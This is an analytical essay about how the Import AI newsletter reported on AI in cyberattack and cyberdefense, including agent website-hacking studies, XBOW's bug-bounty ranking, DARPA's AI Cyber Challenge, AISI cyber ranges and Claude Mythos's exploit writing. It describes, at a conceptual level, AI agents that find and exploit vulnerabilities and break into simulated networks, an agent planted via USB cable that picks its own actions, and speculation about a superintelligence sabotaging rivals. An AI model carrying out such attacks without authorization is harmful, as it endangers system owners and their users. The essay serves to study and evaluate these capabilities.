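# How the Import AI newsletter has covered AI in cyberattack and cyberdefense

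## What Import AI is, and the ideas its cyber reporting relies on

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about AI research. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, has written it since the summer of 2016. A typical issue discusses a few new papers and ends with a short piece of science fiction. The newsletter has more than 100,000 readers a week, according to *Unfinished Revolutions*, an event page from the University of Oxford's Schwarzman Centre. One recurring subject is computer security, specifically whether AI systems can find flaws in software, break into networks, or repair code before an attacker breaks in.

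Clark has a background in literature and creative writing, and was a technology reporter at Bloomberg and The Register before moving to OpenAI in 2016. Five years later he and six others founded Anthropic (Lake, 2026, *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*). He started at OpenAI as strategy and communications director, a job he told *Import AI* readers "basically entails explaining AI to the world". He said he would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time. He later became OpenAI's policy director and then Anthropic's head of policy. In March 2026 Anthropic made him Head of Public Benefit and put him in charge of a new research group, the Anthropic Institute.

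### How to read an item

In *Import AI 458*, Clark describes his routine of reading a paper, working to understand it, and writing a summary and a note on why it matters. The note usually comes at the end of the item under the heading "Why this matters", though the earliest issues had no such heading and a whole item might be one paragraph long. The summary covers what the researchers did and found, while the note gives Clark's opinion. Because both are written in the same confident voice, a few lines apart, a reader can easily mistake Clark's conclusions for the study's findings.

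An item in *Import AI 361*, from early 2024, shows the gap between what a study measured and what Clark concluded from it. Researchers at Huawei's Russian institute further trained a freely available language model with 13 billion parameters on collections of known software flaws, including 624 from open-source Java projects. The retrained model distinguished flawed code from sound code better than an earlier model did. Under "Why this matters", Clark argued that AI capabilities will spread as fast as adapting a model becomes cheap and easy, and that far more capable specialized systems are already within reach of anyone willing to make the effort. The study measured how well one model sorted code and did not examine how fast such methods spread or who adopts them, though Clark may well be right.

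Clark also has a professional and financial stake in the subject. Anthropic develops and sells Claude, a family of AI models that many of the studies he covers use. The institute he leads includes the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of the models' abilities. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) describes one project in which Claude searched the Firefox browser's code for flaws and the team then tested whether it could work out how to exploit them unaided. When Import AI reports on such work, Clark is writing about his own staff. Lake cites a Forbes estimate that Clark's fortune was $23.3 billion after Anthropic went public in November 2026. All seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, though the pledge is revocable, according to the company's prospectus. Clark's remaining fifth would be worth more than $4 billion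 at that price.

It isn't obvious how this conflict of interest would affect Clark's coverage. An alarming result about Claude might lead regulators to act against Anthropic, but it also advertises how capable the product is. The more likely bias is toward finding results important. Clark lists the new software flaws found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos model among the milestones of recent AI progress. He tells readers on the newsletter's subscription page that he co-founded the company, but disclosure doesn't correct for any bias.

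### From a flaw to a repair

Suppose a company sells appointment software to dental clinics. The software checks that a patient has logged in, but the programmer forgot to make it check whose record she is requesting. She can therefore see another patient's record by changing the record number in the page address.

The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend. It is also a *zero-day* as long as the company doesn't know about it, because the company has had zero days to prepare a repair. A patient who stumbles on the flaw has done no damage yet. To do damage at scale, she needs an *exploit*, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability. For the dental software, this is a few lines of code that step through every record number and save whatever comes back, which take ten minutes to write. For a modern browser, it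 can take an expert weeks, because the exploit must also get past other protections, and many flaws never yield a usable exploit.

The company responds with a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Installing it protects a clinic from this flaw, but clinics that delay may be worse off than before, because anyone can compare the old and new versions and see what the company corrected. This is why security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the maker and publish only once a patch exists, a custom called responsible disclosure.

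"An AI found 500 vulnerabilities" and "an AI wrote a working exploit" are quite different claims, and neither shows whether anyone has installed a patch.

### Contests, penetration tests and cyber ranges

Most of what researchers know about AI hacking comes from tests, and some of these tests resemble real attacks much more closely than others.

In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, each security puzzle hides a string of characters, the flag, and producing the flag proves that the player solved the puzzle. CTFs are cheap to run and a computer can score them, which makes them attractive for testing AI. But a puzzle's author plants a flaw and makes sure that someone can find it, while real software may have no flaw that anyone can find. CTFs also usually have no defender watching and no penalty for a wrong guess. People post solutions to older contests online, where they can end up in a model's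 training data.

In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, brought seven autonomous systems to Las Vegas for the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. They had ten hours to find flaws in unfamiliar software, attack one another and patch themselves. Clark (2016) covered the final in the second issue of *Import AI* and admired the way the winner, Mayhem, concentrated its computing power on promising weak points, "like a sophisticated, thieving octopus". The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2022) pointed out in *Robot Hacking Games* that none of the teams used modern machine learning. He also described at least seven similar contests in China. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) noted in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that Mayhem did badly when it later faced human experts.

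A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. If the system is in real use, success is strong evidence that an attacker could get in too. But the tester works under easier conditions than a criminal, because the owner has agreed to the test and set its limits, and the tester can be detected without fear of arrest. Success against one poorly maintained network is also weak evidence about other networks.

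A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people can practice and measure attacks. Its advantage over a CTF is that it tests a longer attack. The attacker has to get in, collect passwords, move from machine to machine and reach a final target, and a mistake at one step can spoil the later ones. That makes ranges a good test for *agents*, language models that run in a loop with access to tools and so can act over many steps. How much a success means depends on which defenses the builders included. If the range has no alarms and nobody to respond to them, an agent that reaches the target has shown that it can take over an unmonitored network. Plenty of small organizations have networks like that, though a large bank should not.

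All these tests can also underestimate what a model can do. A model that fails today might succeed with better tools, clearer instructions or ten times as many attempts, so a failing score is weak evidence that it can't carry out an attack. Tests of ability also can't show what criminals are doing with the models they already have, so reports of actual incidents are needed to learn that.

### Offense and defense

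People who study security use the term *offense-defense balance* for whether a technology makes attacking easier and cheaper relative to defending, or the reverse. The usual argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one flaw, while defenders have to cover them all.

Suppose a program contains 100 exploitable flaws, and the defender's search has a 99% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance of catching all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so even this defender will more often than not miss at least one.

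The attacker still has to find that opening, and here the defender has some advantages. A software company can search its own source code before anyone else sees the product. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, so the side that looks first benefits. An exploit may work against every copy of a program, but one patch protects every user who installs it. Brundage and colleagues counted this among their reasons for optimism and urged companies to use AI to find vulnerabilities in their own products before adversaries do. They also pointed out that a system that examines software for vulnerabilities is equally useful to attackers and defenders, so searching first matters more than having the tool.

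Defenders have since taken up that idea on a large scale. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says they used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. The figure covers flaws found, not patches installed, and comes from the company that sells Claude.

The weak point in the case for defense is that a defense protects only those who install it. Brundage and colleagues observed that most users remain open to simple attacks on unpatched systems, and they built a fictional scenario around the problem. In it, engineers use neural networks to improve fuzzing, an automated method of feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see what breaks. For a year or two this makes big companies and some governments safer. Then criminal gangs use the same technique to keep adding new exploits to a piece of ransomware, malicious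 software that locks victims' data until they pay. Fully patched computers mostly resist it, but older phones, laptops and household devices do not, and tens of millions of people pay 300 euros each. Clark, Page and Amodei highlighted this scenario in *Preparing for malicious uses of AI*, the OpenAI blog post that introduced the work.

AI can therefore help some defenders while leaving others worse off. A browser maker whose updates install automatically may gain from AI in the same year that a hospital with fifteen-year-old machines loses. The outcome depends largely on which step AI speeds up most. Finding flaws, writing exploits and writing patches all involve working with code, which language models do well. Installing patches often requires scheduling downtime, testing old equipment and finding the budget, and AI seems unlikely to speed that up nearly as much. If the first three steps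 shrink from weeks to hours while installation takes as long as it does now, organizations that are already slow to patch will be exposed for more of the time.

### What Clark and his co-authors predicted in 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 and appeared a year later. Its 26 authors are listed in order of contribution. Clark, then at OpenAI, is third, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, is last. The report covers digital, physical and political security, and considers only technology that already existed or looked plausible within five years.

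Their central prediction for digital security was that attacks would get cheaper and more people would therefore carry them out. They reasoned that a trained AI system can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, which would let in attackers who could not have afforded the labor. Attackers who already had the means could run more copies of the system and attack more often. New AI methods also spread quickly, since other researchers can often reproduce them within days or weeks. Together, these properties would make it worthwhile to attack victims who were not worth the effort before.

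Brundage and colleagues used spear phishing as their example. Ordinary phishing sends the same fraudulent message to huge numbers of people and needs only a tiny fraction of them to fall for it. Spear phishing works better because the attacker studies the victim and writes something personal, but that takes skilled work, which limits the number of targets. If a machine can do the studying and the writing, the attacker can send personal messages to huge numbers of people.

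They also expected new kinds of attack that people could not carry out by hand, such as convincing imitations of a particular person's voice, or malware that makes its own decisions inside a computer with no outside connection. Attacks in general would become more effective, more precisely aimed and harder to trace. They foresaw hacking systems that learn from the patterns of past vulnerabilities to find new ones and write the exploits. They thought such tools might eventually outperform human hackers, "though perhaps not for some time".

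The authors acknowledged that their evidence was thin. Researchers at the security firm ZeroFox had built a system that wrote tailored tweets with a high click rate. Another group had trained a program to alter malicious software until it slipped past antivirus products. Researchers trying to improve security had done all of this work, and the authors knew of no publicly documented AI attack by anyone else. In a survey at Black Hat, a large security conference, 62% of respondents expected such attacks within twelve months.

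These forecasts are hard to score. They give a direction but no sizes and few dates, and they hold only "absent the development of adequate defenses", so a decade with few attacks could have been credited to the defenders. The paper also expressly left open the long-run balance between attack and defense. Its checkable claim is that AI will let people with less money and less training do what used to take an expert. For hacking, the paper mainly considered neural networks that guide fuzzing and systems that learn by trial and error, but other methods later made the news. Its five-year horizon ended in early 2023, just as GPT-4 appeared, and researchers then began to test general-purpose language models of that kind as hackers.

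Clark wrote more bluntly on his own than in the joint text. In *Import AI #83*, Clark (2018) called AI an "omni-use" technology and said this made rules to stop bad people from misusing it "(mostly) a non-starter". He put his hopes in community norms and standards for sharing information. He thought the habit of publishing everything openly was "somewhat acceptable today but probably unacceptable in the future". The joint text leaves this question open. It dwells on the benefits of openness and warns against using fears of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is commercial.

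Clark has continued to worry about this. Six years later, after a study in which GPT-4 broke into test websites and every openly available model failed, he asked what would happen once models as capable as GPT-4 were free to download. The question is fair, because nobody can supervise or withdraw an *open-weight* model, one whose parameters anyone can copy and run. But Clark co-founded a company that sells access to closed models, so the question also suits his commercial interests, and the warning he signed in 2018 applies to him as much as to anyone.

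## 2023 to 2025: from first hacking tests to DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within weeks people were trying it in hacking contests. *Import AI 327* covered one early test at a contest run by BSides, a family of community security conferences. Clark later wrote that GPT-4 could do "some non-trivial parts" of the competition.

A contestant at BSides San Francisco that April described this kind of help in *Capturing the Flag with GPT-4* (2023). For one puzzle, the organizers split a secret into seven parts, any five of which could recover it, and posted them around the venue as QR codes. The contestant found six and pasted them into GPT-4, which wrote a program that produced the flag on the first try. In another puzzle, a program would not run until the player met a series of odd conditions. GPT-4 supplied commands the contestant had never heard of, but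 some of its suggestions failed, and for one of the conditions the contestant gave up on its advice and found a simpler way. GPT-4 also couldn't take in a whole application at once, so it had to work from small pieces.

A person still chose the puzzles, ran the code and noticed when an answer was wrong. The model was useful help for a hacker, but it was unclear whether it could attack anything by itself.

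In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks. It expected attackers to improve their existing methods through 2025, with little that was fundamentally new. Clark covered the forecast in *Import AI 358* and went further, writing that attack and defense were now both on the same kind of "scaling law" as the rest of AI, meaning that they would improve predictably as models grew. The agency had based its forecast on classified intelligence and industry knowledge. It hadn't measured how hacking skill changes with model size, which almost nobody had done at that point.

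### The Illinois website study

A month later Clark covered *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), in which five researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign let language models attack websites without a human helper. They built working sites, each with a database, and isolated them from the internet. The sites covered 15 types of vulnerability. In one of the simplest, SQL injection, a site runs text that a visitor types into a form as a database command. The hardest required the attacker to combine two techniques and trick an administrator's browser into changing a password.

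The researchers turned each model into an agent by connecting it to a web browser, a command line and a tool for running Python code. They also gave it six public documents about web hacking. They told it to be creative, try different strategies and follow promising ones to the end, but not which flaw to look for. Each agent had a goal, such as stealing private user data, and ten minutes to reach it. It got five tries at each vulnerability, and one success was enough, since an attacker needs to get in only once.

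GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities, or 73%, including all four that the researchers had rated easy, five of the six medium ones and two of the five hard ones. GPT-3.5 exploited only one, a SQL injection (6.7%), and the eight open models exploited none. GPT-4 was much less reliable than 73% suggests, because it had five tries at each vulnerability. It succeeded in 32 of the 75 individual runs, or 42.7%. Without the documents and detailed instructions, it exploited only two vulnerabilities, or 13%.

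Clark repeated the paper's estimate that it costs about $9.81 "to attempt a hack on a website", against perhaps $80 for a human. The wording is the paper's own, but it's misleading. An attempt cost $4.19 on average, and the researchers divided this by the success rate to allow for failures:

$4.189 ÷ 0.427 = $9.81

So $9.81 is the expected cost of one *success*, averaged over all the test sites. The same arithmetic gives about $21 for a flaw that GPT-4 exploited once in five tries, and no figure for the four flaws it never exploited.

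The human figure is less well supported, because nobody timed an analyst or measured how often one would succeed. Fang and colleagues guessed that an analyst paid $50 an hour would need 20 minutes to check a site for one vulnerability and would make five attempts. That comes to about $83, which they rounded to $80. Per attempt, the agent costs roughly $4 and the analyst $17, so the agent's advantage shrinks from eightfold to fourfold. The researchers called the numbers rough approximations, but they do support the modest conclusion that hacking by AI was already cheap enough to be worthwhile for a criminal, at least against sites known to have a flaw.

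Most sites aren't known to have a flaw, and an experiment that Clark's item left out shows how much this matters. Fang and colleagues also had their best agent look for flaws in about 50 real websites, favoring old ones that looked neglected. It found one, on a site that held no personal information, so the flaw was worth nothing to a thief. The researchers couldn't reach the site's owner. If each site took a single run at the average price, finding that flaw cost around $210.

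*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), a follow-up from Illinois, separated finding a flaw from exploiting it. "One-day" vulnerabilities are flaws already made public but not yet patched everywhere. The researchers collected 15 in real software. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the public description of the flaw, and one (7%) without it. GPT-3.5, eight open models and the ordinary scanning programs the researchers tried exploited none.

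In the two studies, GPT-4 was good at finding flaws in small test sites that researchers had built around textbook mistakes, but bad at finding them in real programs unless someone told it what was wrong. For defenders in 2024, the more immediate danger was therefore the period between a flaw's publication and the installation of the patch.

### What Clark made of it

Clark concluded cautiously in *Import AI 361* that AI systems "really might change the threat landscape", and the study supports that. It gives much weaker support to the researchers' claim, which he also repeated, that they had found a scaling law for hacking. They compared ten models of different makes, and among the open ones size was a poor predictor of performance. The best open model, OpenChat 3.5, had only 7 billion parameters. It tried to exploit the right vulnerability in about a quarter of its runs, though it never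 completed an attack, while a model ten times as large often failed because it couldn't use the tools properly.

This detail also bears on Clark's question about open models catching up with GPT-4, which he expected "in a couple of years". If open models were failing largely because they handled tools badly and didn't learn from a website's responses, the gap was likely to close quickly. Fang and colleagues predicted that further tuning would make open models capable of hacking websites. By 2026, Clark's question was no longer hypothetical, since every model in the study was long obsolete and open models had far surpassed the GPT-4 of early 2024.

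Real attackers were using AI for more routine tasks at the time. In the same issue, Clark reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had shut out five groups linked to governments. These groups had mostly used OpenAI's services to look up public information, translate, find coding errors and do basic programming. Others may have been running hacking agents without the companies noticing, but the reported uses fit the British forecast that attackers would do their usual work a little faster.

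Two issues later, in *Import AI 363*, Clark covered a New York University study that compared AI models with people. The researchers tested three models on 26 puzzles from the 2023 Cybersecurity Awareness Week, a student-oriented hacking competition. GPT-4 scored 1,319 points and would have placed 135th, in the top 11.5%. In his headline, Clark placed it "in the 88th percentile of hackers".

That overstates the result. The ranking listed nearly 1,200 teams, many of which had evidently solved very little. GPT-3.5 placed in the middle with just 235 points. Beating most entrants in an open contest is quite different from beating most working hackers. Still, GPT-4 was far ahead of half the field, which was enough to support Clark's more careful claim that such models could speed up hackers' work.

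He added that they held promise for defense as well as offense. The contest provided little evidence about defense, because it awarded points for flags and none for repairs.

### XBOW reaches the top of HackerOne

By the summer of 2025, AI systems were finding flaws in real companies' software, and in much larger numbers than before. Under the heading "AI pentesting systems out-compete humans", Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 420* that an AI system built by the startup XBOW had taken first place on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for vulnerabilities in their products. Some companies pay a reward, called a bug bounty, for each valid report, while others run disclosure programs, which give people a safe way to report a flaw but usually pay nothing.

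XBOW had topped the US ranking, which orders participants by reputation. Telecomlive's *AI tool Xbow is one of America's best hackers* cites HackerOne's cofounder Michiel Prins as saying that reputation reflects how many vulnerabilities a participant has found and how important each one is. A system that can examine many companies' software at once, without rest, has an advantage on this measure because it could reach the top through many ordinary finds without ever matching the best human on a difficult one.

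XBOW published a breakdown of its nearly 1,060 reports. By then, companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and classed another 303 as "triaged", which in most cases meant that a disclosure program had acknowledged the problem but taken no further action. Another 158 were new or awaiting review. Of the rest, 208 duplicated earlier reports, 209 were "informative" (a label for reports that don't call for a fix), and 36 didn't apply.

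So companies had confirmed about 41% of the reports and fixed 12%, which is a real achievement. The duplicates are also slight evidence of XBOW's skill, since most were genuine problems that somebody else had reported first. But the breakdown weakens Clark's conclusion that the system was "competitive with economically incentivized humans". If many of its accepted reports went to programs that pay nothing, it had few professional bounty hunters to compete with there. Comparing XBOW's earnings with those of human hunters, or their results on the same paid programs over the same period, would have been a better test.

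Clark also quoted the company's statement that the system "requires no human input". The search ran without human input, but XBOW's security team reviewed the findings before submitting them, as HackerOne's rules for automated tools required. The ranking therefore measured the system and its human reviewers together.

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, the New York University professor who leads XBOW, explained in NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* that the company limited false alarms by confirming findings with ordinary, non-AI checks. For instance, a program can test whether an attack really retrieved a file that should have been out of reach. The language model can then be wrong many times without wasting people's time. Dolan-Gavitt advised against trusting a language model that reports a vulnerability.

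XBOW (2025) announced in August that it had reached first place worldwide as well. The retrospective *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* points out that most of the findings behind the original announcement date from when OpenAI's o3-mini was the state of the art. Better models soon surpassed o3-mini, so the ranking probably owed a lot to the checks, the tools and the large number of targets, which makes it weaker evidence of how good language models had become at hacking.

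Later that year, *Import AI 428* covered what an intruder does once inside a computer. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities, had built a USB cable that launches an AI agent on the computer it is plugged into. Ordinary malicious software follows a script, but the agent looks around the machine and decides what to do next. A human intruder has to spend time on each victim, while an agent could make some of the same judgments on many machines at once, though in this demonstration somebody still had to plug in the cable.

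### Searching before release

In the autumn of 2024, Big Sleep, an agent built by Google's security researchers and Google DeepMind, gave an early example of defenders finding a flaw before attackers did. It discovered an exploitable memory flaw in a development version of SQLite, a small database program built into a huge number of phones, browsers and other products. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day it was reported, before it reached an official release.

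This is the best case for defense, but it doesn't help with flaws already in old software. One find also can't show how many others the agent missed, because judging that requires knowing how many flaws there are.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA launched the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023, seven years after the Cyber Grand Challenge that Clark had covered in his second issue. This time the task was purely defensive. The teams worked on real open-source programs of the kind that hospitals, banks and utilities depend on, and DARPA planted flaws in them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to support the teams with their models and expertise.

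Each team built a *cyber reasoning system*, a program that finds and repairs vulnerabilities without human help. For example, a system might examine software that opens image files. The software reads the picture's size from the top of the file and sets aside that much memory, but never checks that the rest of the file will fit. A language model reading the code might flag this as suspicious. The system then has to confirm the flaw, typically by using the model and a fuzzer together to produce a file that makes the software crash. The crash is evidence that the flaw is real, and the file becomes a test. The system then writes a patch, which might be one line that rejects files of the wrong size. It rebuilds the software and opens the bad file again. If the software doesn't crash and still passes its usual tests, the patch is ready to submit.

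The last check is the least certain, because a patch can stop one crash but leave a slightly different route to the same flaw, or break a feature that the tests don't cover. Still, in this sequence a language model's guess must pass two checks before it reaches a human maintainer.

At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 37% of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 25%. Seven teams advanced to the final a year later, and their systems searched 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities, or 86%, and patched 43.

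The systems patched 43 of the 63 vulnerabilities in the final, or 68%. DARPA describes this as 68% of the vulnerabilities identified, but the systems found 54 and patched about 80% of those. DARPA first gave the total as 70 and later corrected it, so early accounts of the final understate the success rates.

These totals combine the results of all seven teams. A flaw counted as found if any system found it, so a software project that adopted only one system should expect less than 86%. The improvement since the semifinal is still impressive, but it can't all be credited to better language models, since the teams also had another year to work on the rest of their systems.

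The systems found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. DARPA said it was disclosing them responsibly to the software's maintainers, who had already found and patched one independently. The teams supplied only 11 patches for these vulnerabilities, so some reached maintainers without a fix even though the contest rewarded repair. The gap between finding and patching became far larger in 2026.

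Speed was the systems' clearest advantage. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, mostly because the contest awarded more points for fast patches. Still, a human team would struggle to match that speed across so much unfamiliar code. Four teams produced one-line patches, and one successful patch ran to more than 300 lines.

The average cost was about $152 per competition task. DARPA compared this with bug bounties, which run from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison makes the systems look cheaper than they are, because a task is not the same as a confirmed flaw and the figure excludes development costs. The top three prizes alone came to $8.5 million. For a maintainer who can download a finished system, though, the relevant cost is that of running it.

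Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize. Its members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. Trail of Bits, a small New York security company, came second, and Theori, a team of American and South Korean researchers, came third. Google, OpenAI and Clark's own company, Anthropic, had each given the finalists $350,000 in credits for their models, so the event was also good publicity for companies that his newsletter covers.

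All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the announcement. This partly addresses the worry that only rich companies could afford AI defenses, but a small project still needs someone to install the system, pay for the computing and review the patches. DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, set aside another $1.4 million for the teams to fit their technology into software that critical infrastructure uses.

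## January to June 2026: measured growth in attack skill, and Claude Mythos

In March and April 2026, Import AI covered two studies of how quickly AI systems were improving at cyberattacks. One measured how far agents got through a simulated break-in, and the other compared agents with human experts by the length of the tasks they could finish. The day after the newsletter covered the second study, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete the simulated break-in.

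### A 32-step attack on a company network

The first study came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 450*, described its two cyber ranges. The larger one imitates a company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps. The agent starts inside the network, past the outer defenses. It has to map the machines, find their weaknesses, use each captured machine to reach the next part of the network, and take control of the whole network. The smaller range has seven steps and imitates an industrial control system, the equipment that runs machinery in a plant.

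AISI gave every model the same budget of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The budget limits how long an agent can keep working. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 averages 16 steps with the larger budget, which fits that improvement. An attacker who can't get the newest model can therefore make up part of the difference by paying for a longer run.

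The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert only about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. The step count therefore overstates the agent's progress, because the remaining ten steps would take an expert around 48 minutes each, compared with around 16 for the completed ones. The 14-hour estimate is also uncertain, since AISI later put the figure at 20 hours.

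Clark concluded that fully autonomous hacking agents were "getting close" but not yet "set it and forget it". That was a fair reading, but it was out of date within weeks. He also predicted that such agents would make attacks cheaper and "multiply the number of actors" able to carry them out. The range couldn't test this prediction, but the research organization RAND provides some evidence for it in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. In RAND's experiment, people had eight hours to solve hard CTF puzzles with the help of August 2025 chatbots, and both novices and technically trained participants struggled. By the time RAND published, people with no security expertise could solve all the same puzzles by handing them to an agent such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. More people can now do this work, though the experiment didn't measure how many of them want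 to commit crimes.

AISI's range has no defenders, no security tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on several simulated networks, first without defenders and then with AI defenders. The attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time without defenders and 0% to 55% of the time with them. In one military scenario, a defender running on Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a business scenario, it tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of captured machines by 45%. The paper also found that the outcome depended above all on how well the network was monitored, since a defender can't respond to activity that isn't recorded. Results from an undefended range therefore overstate the danger to a well-monitored network, but a success rate as high as 55% is still a serious risk for defended networks.

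### Measuring skill in expert hours

Progress on one cyber range is hard to compare with progress elsewhere. In *Import AI 452*, Clark (2026) covered an attempt by Lyptus Research to measure progress more generally. Lyptus was still growing to a team of three when it published its funding appeal, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*.

Lyptus measured the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The method comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. Researchers first establish how long each task takes a human expert, then run the model on all of them and fit a curve to its successes and failures. A typical curve is

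p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the expert's time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the horizon. A model with a three-hour horizon might solve nearly every ten-minute task and very few that take an expert a week. The number doesn't tell anyone how long the model itself works, which may be only minutes.

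Lyptus drew on seven existing test collections to build a dataset of 291 tasks, with time estimates that ten professional hackers helped calibrate. It found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. The newest models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trends. GLM-5, an open-weight model, was 5.7 months behind.

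If the faster trend continued, the horizon would reach a 40-hour working week in just under two years:

40 ÷ 3.2 = 12.5, which is about 3.64 doublings

3.64 × 5.7 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, that gives November 2027, or early 2029 at the slower rate of 9.8 months.

The starting point is as uncertain as the rate. Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Five times the tokens gave the same improvement as ten months of the trend. Starting from 10.5 hours, the 40-hour mark is 11 months away at the trend's rate.

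The choice of tasks matters too. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), an earlier version of the same research, put the best models of June 2025 at six minutes. Reaching 3.2 hours from there would have taken five doublings in about eight months. That is at least three times as fast as the trend in either study, so much of the jump must come from different tasks and test conditions.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's own measurements. AISI used a stricter standard, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the 50% horizon grew at that rate, it would reach 40 hours in the summer of 2027. But Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above AISI's trend. Mythos succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that AISI expected to take an expert eight hours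 or more. The longest of them takes 12 hours, so AISI couldn't tell at what length Mythos would start to fail. The estimate of November 2027 now looks too late, but nobody can calculate a better date from these tests because the models pass nearly all of them.

Commenting on the Lyptus study, Clark called AI an "everything machine", in which useful and dangerous abilities grow together. Anthropic's account of Mythos supports this view.

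### What Mythos found

Mythos is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic didn't specifically train it to hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributed the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided. The Frontier Red Team in Clark's institute produced the report.

The team put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw. Separate agents then took one file each, read the code, tested possible flaws by running the program, and wrote a report with a demonstration if they found one. A final agent checked whether the reported flaw was real and important.

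Carlini and colleagues reported zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

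Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that many online services use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The crash requires a video frame cut into far more pieces than in any normal video, which random testing is unlikely to produce. The flaw was not very dangerous, since Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

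The bigger change was in writing exploits. The team gave Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox flaws that it had found and Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. Mythos produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos to find a way to take over a program remotely, left it running overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning.

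Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability was one of the main reasons Anthropic limited access to Mythos. Under Project Glasswing, the company offered the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to search important software for flaws before models with similar skills became widely available.

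AISI tested Mythos independently. Mythos completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, as many as the best single run in the March study. It got stuck on the industrial range, but a later version finished that in three of ten attempts and the company network in six. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

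### What Clark said about it

Clark's newsletter gave a careful account of the March range study but said little about Mythos, the model that completed the range. *Import AI 453* (Clark, 2026), published six days after the announcement, has no item on Mythos and mentions faster progress in hacking only in passing. Issue 455 cites the model's scores for programming and for speeding up AI training as evidence that AI research could soon be automated. Issue 458 mentions its discovery of software flaws in half a sentence. Clark may have wanted to avoid promoting his own company's product, though he has readily cited Claude elsewhere.

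The security item in Clark, *Import AI 457*, covered the security firm SentinelOne's analysis of fast16, sabotage software more than 20 years old. Fast16 introduced small errors into engineering and physics calculations, and spread through a facility so that all the computers there would produce the same wrong answer. Clark speculated that a superintelligence might use similar methods to stop rivals from being built, but fast16 involved no AI and isn't evidence for this.

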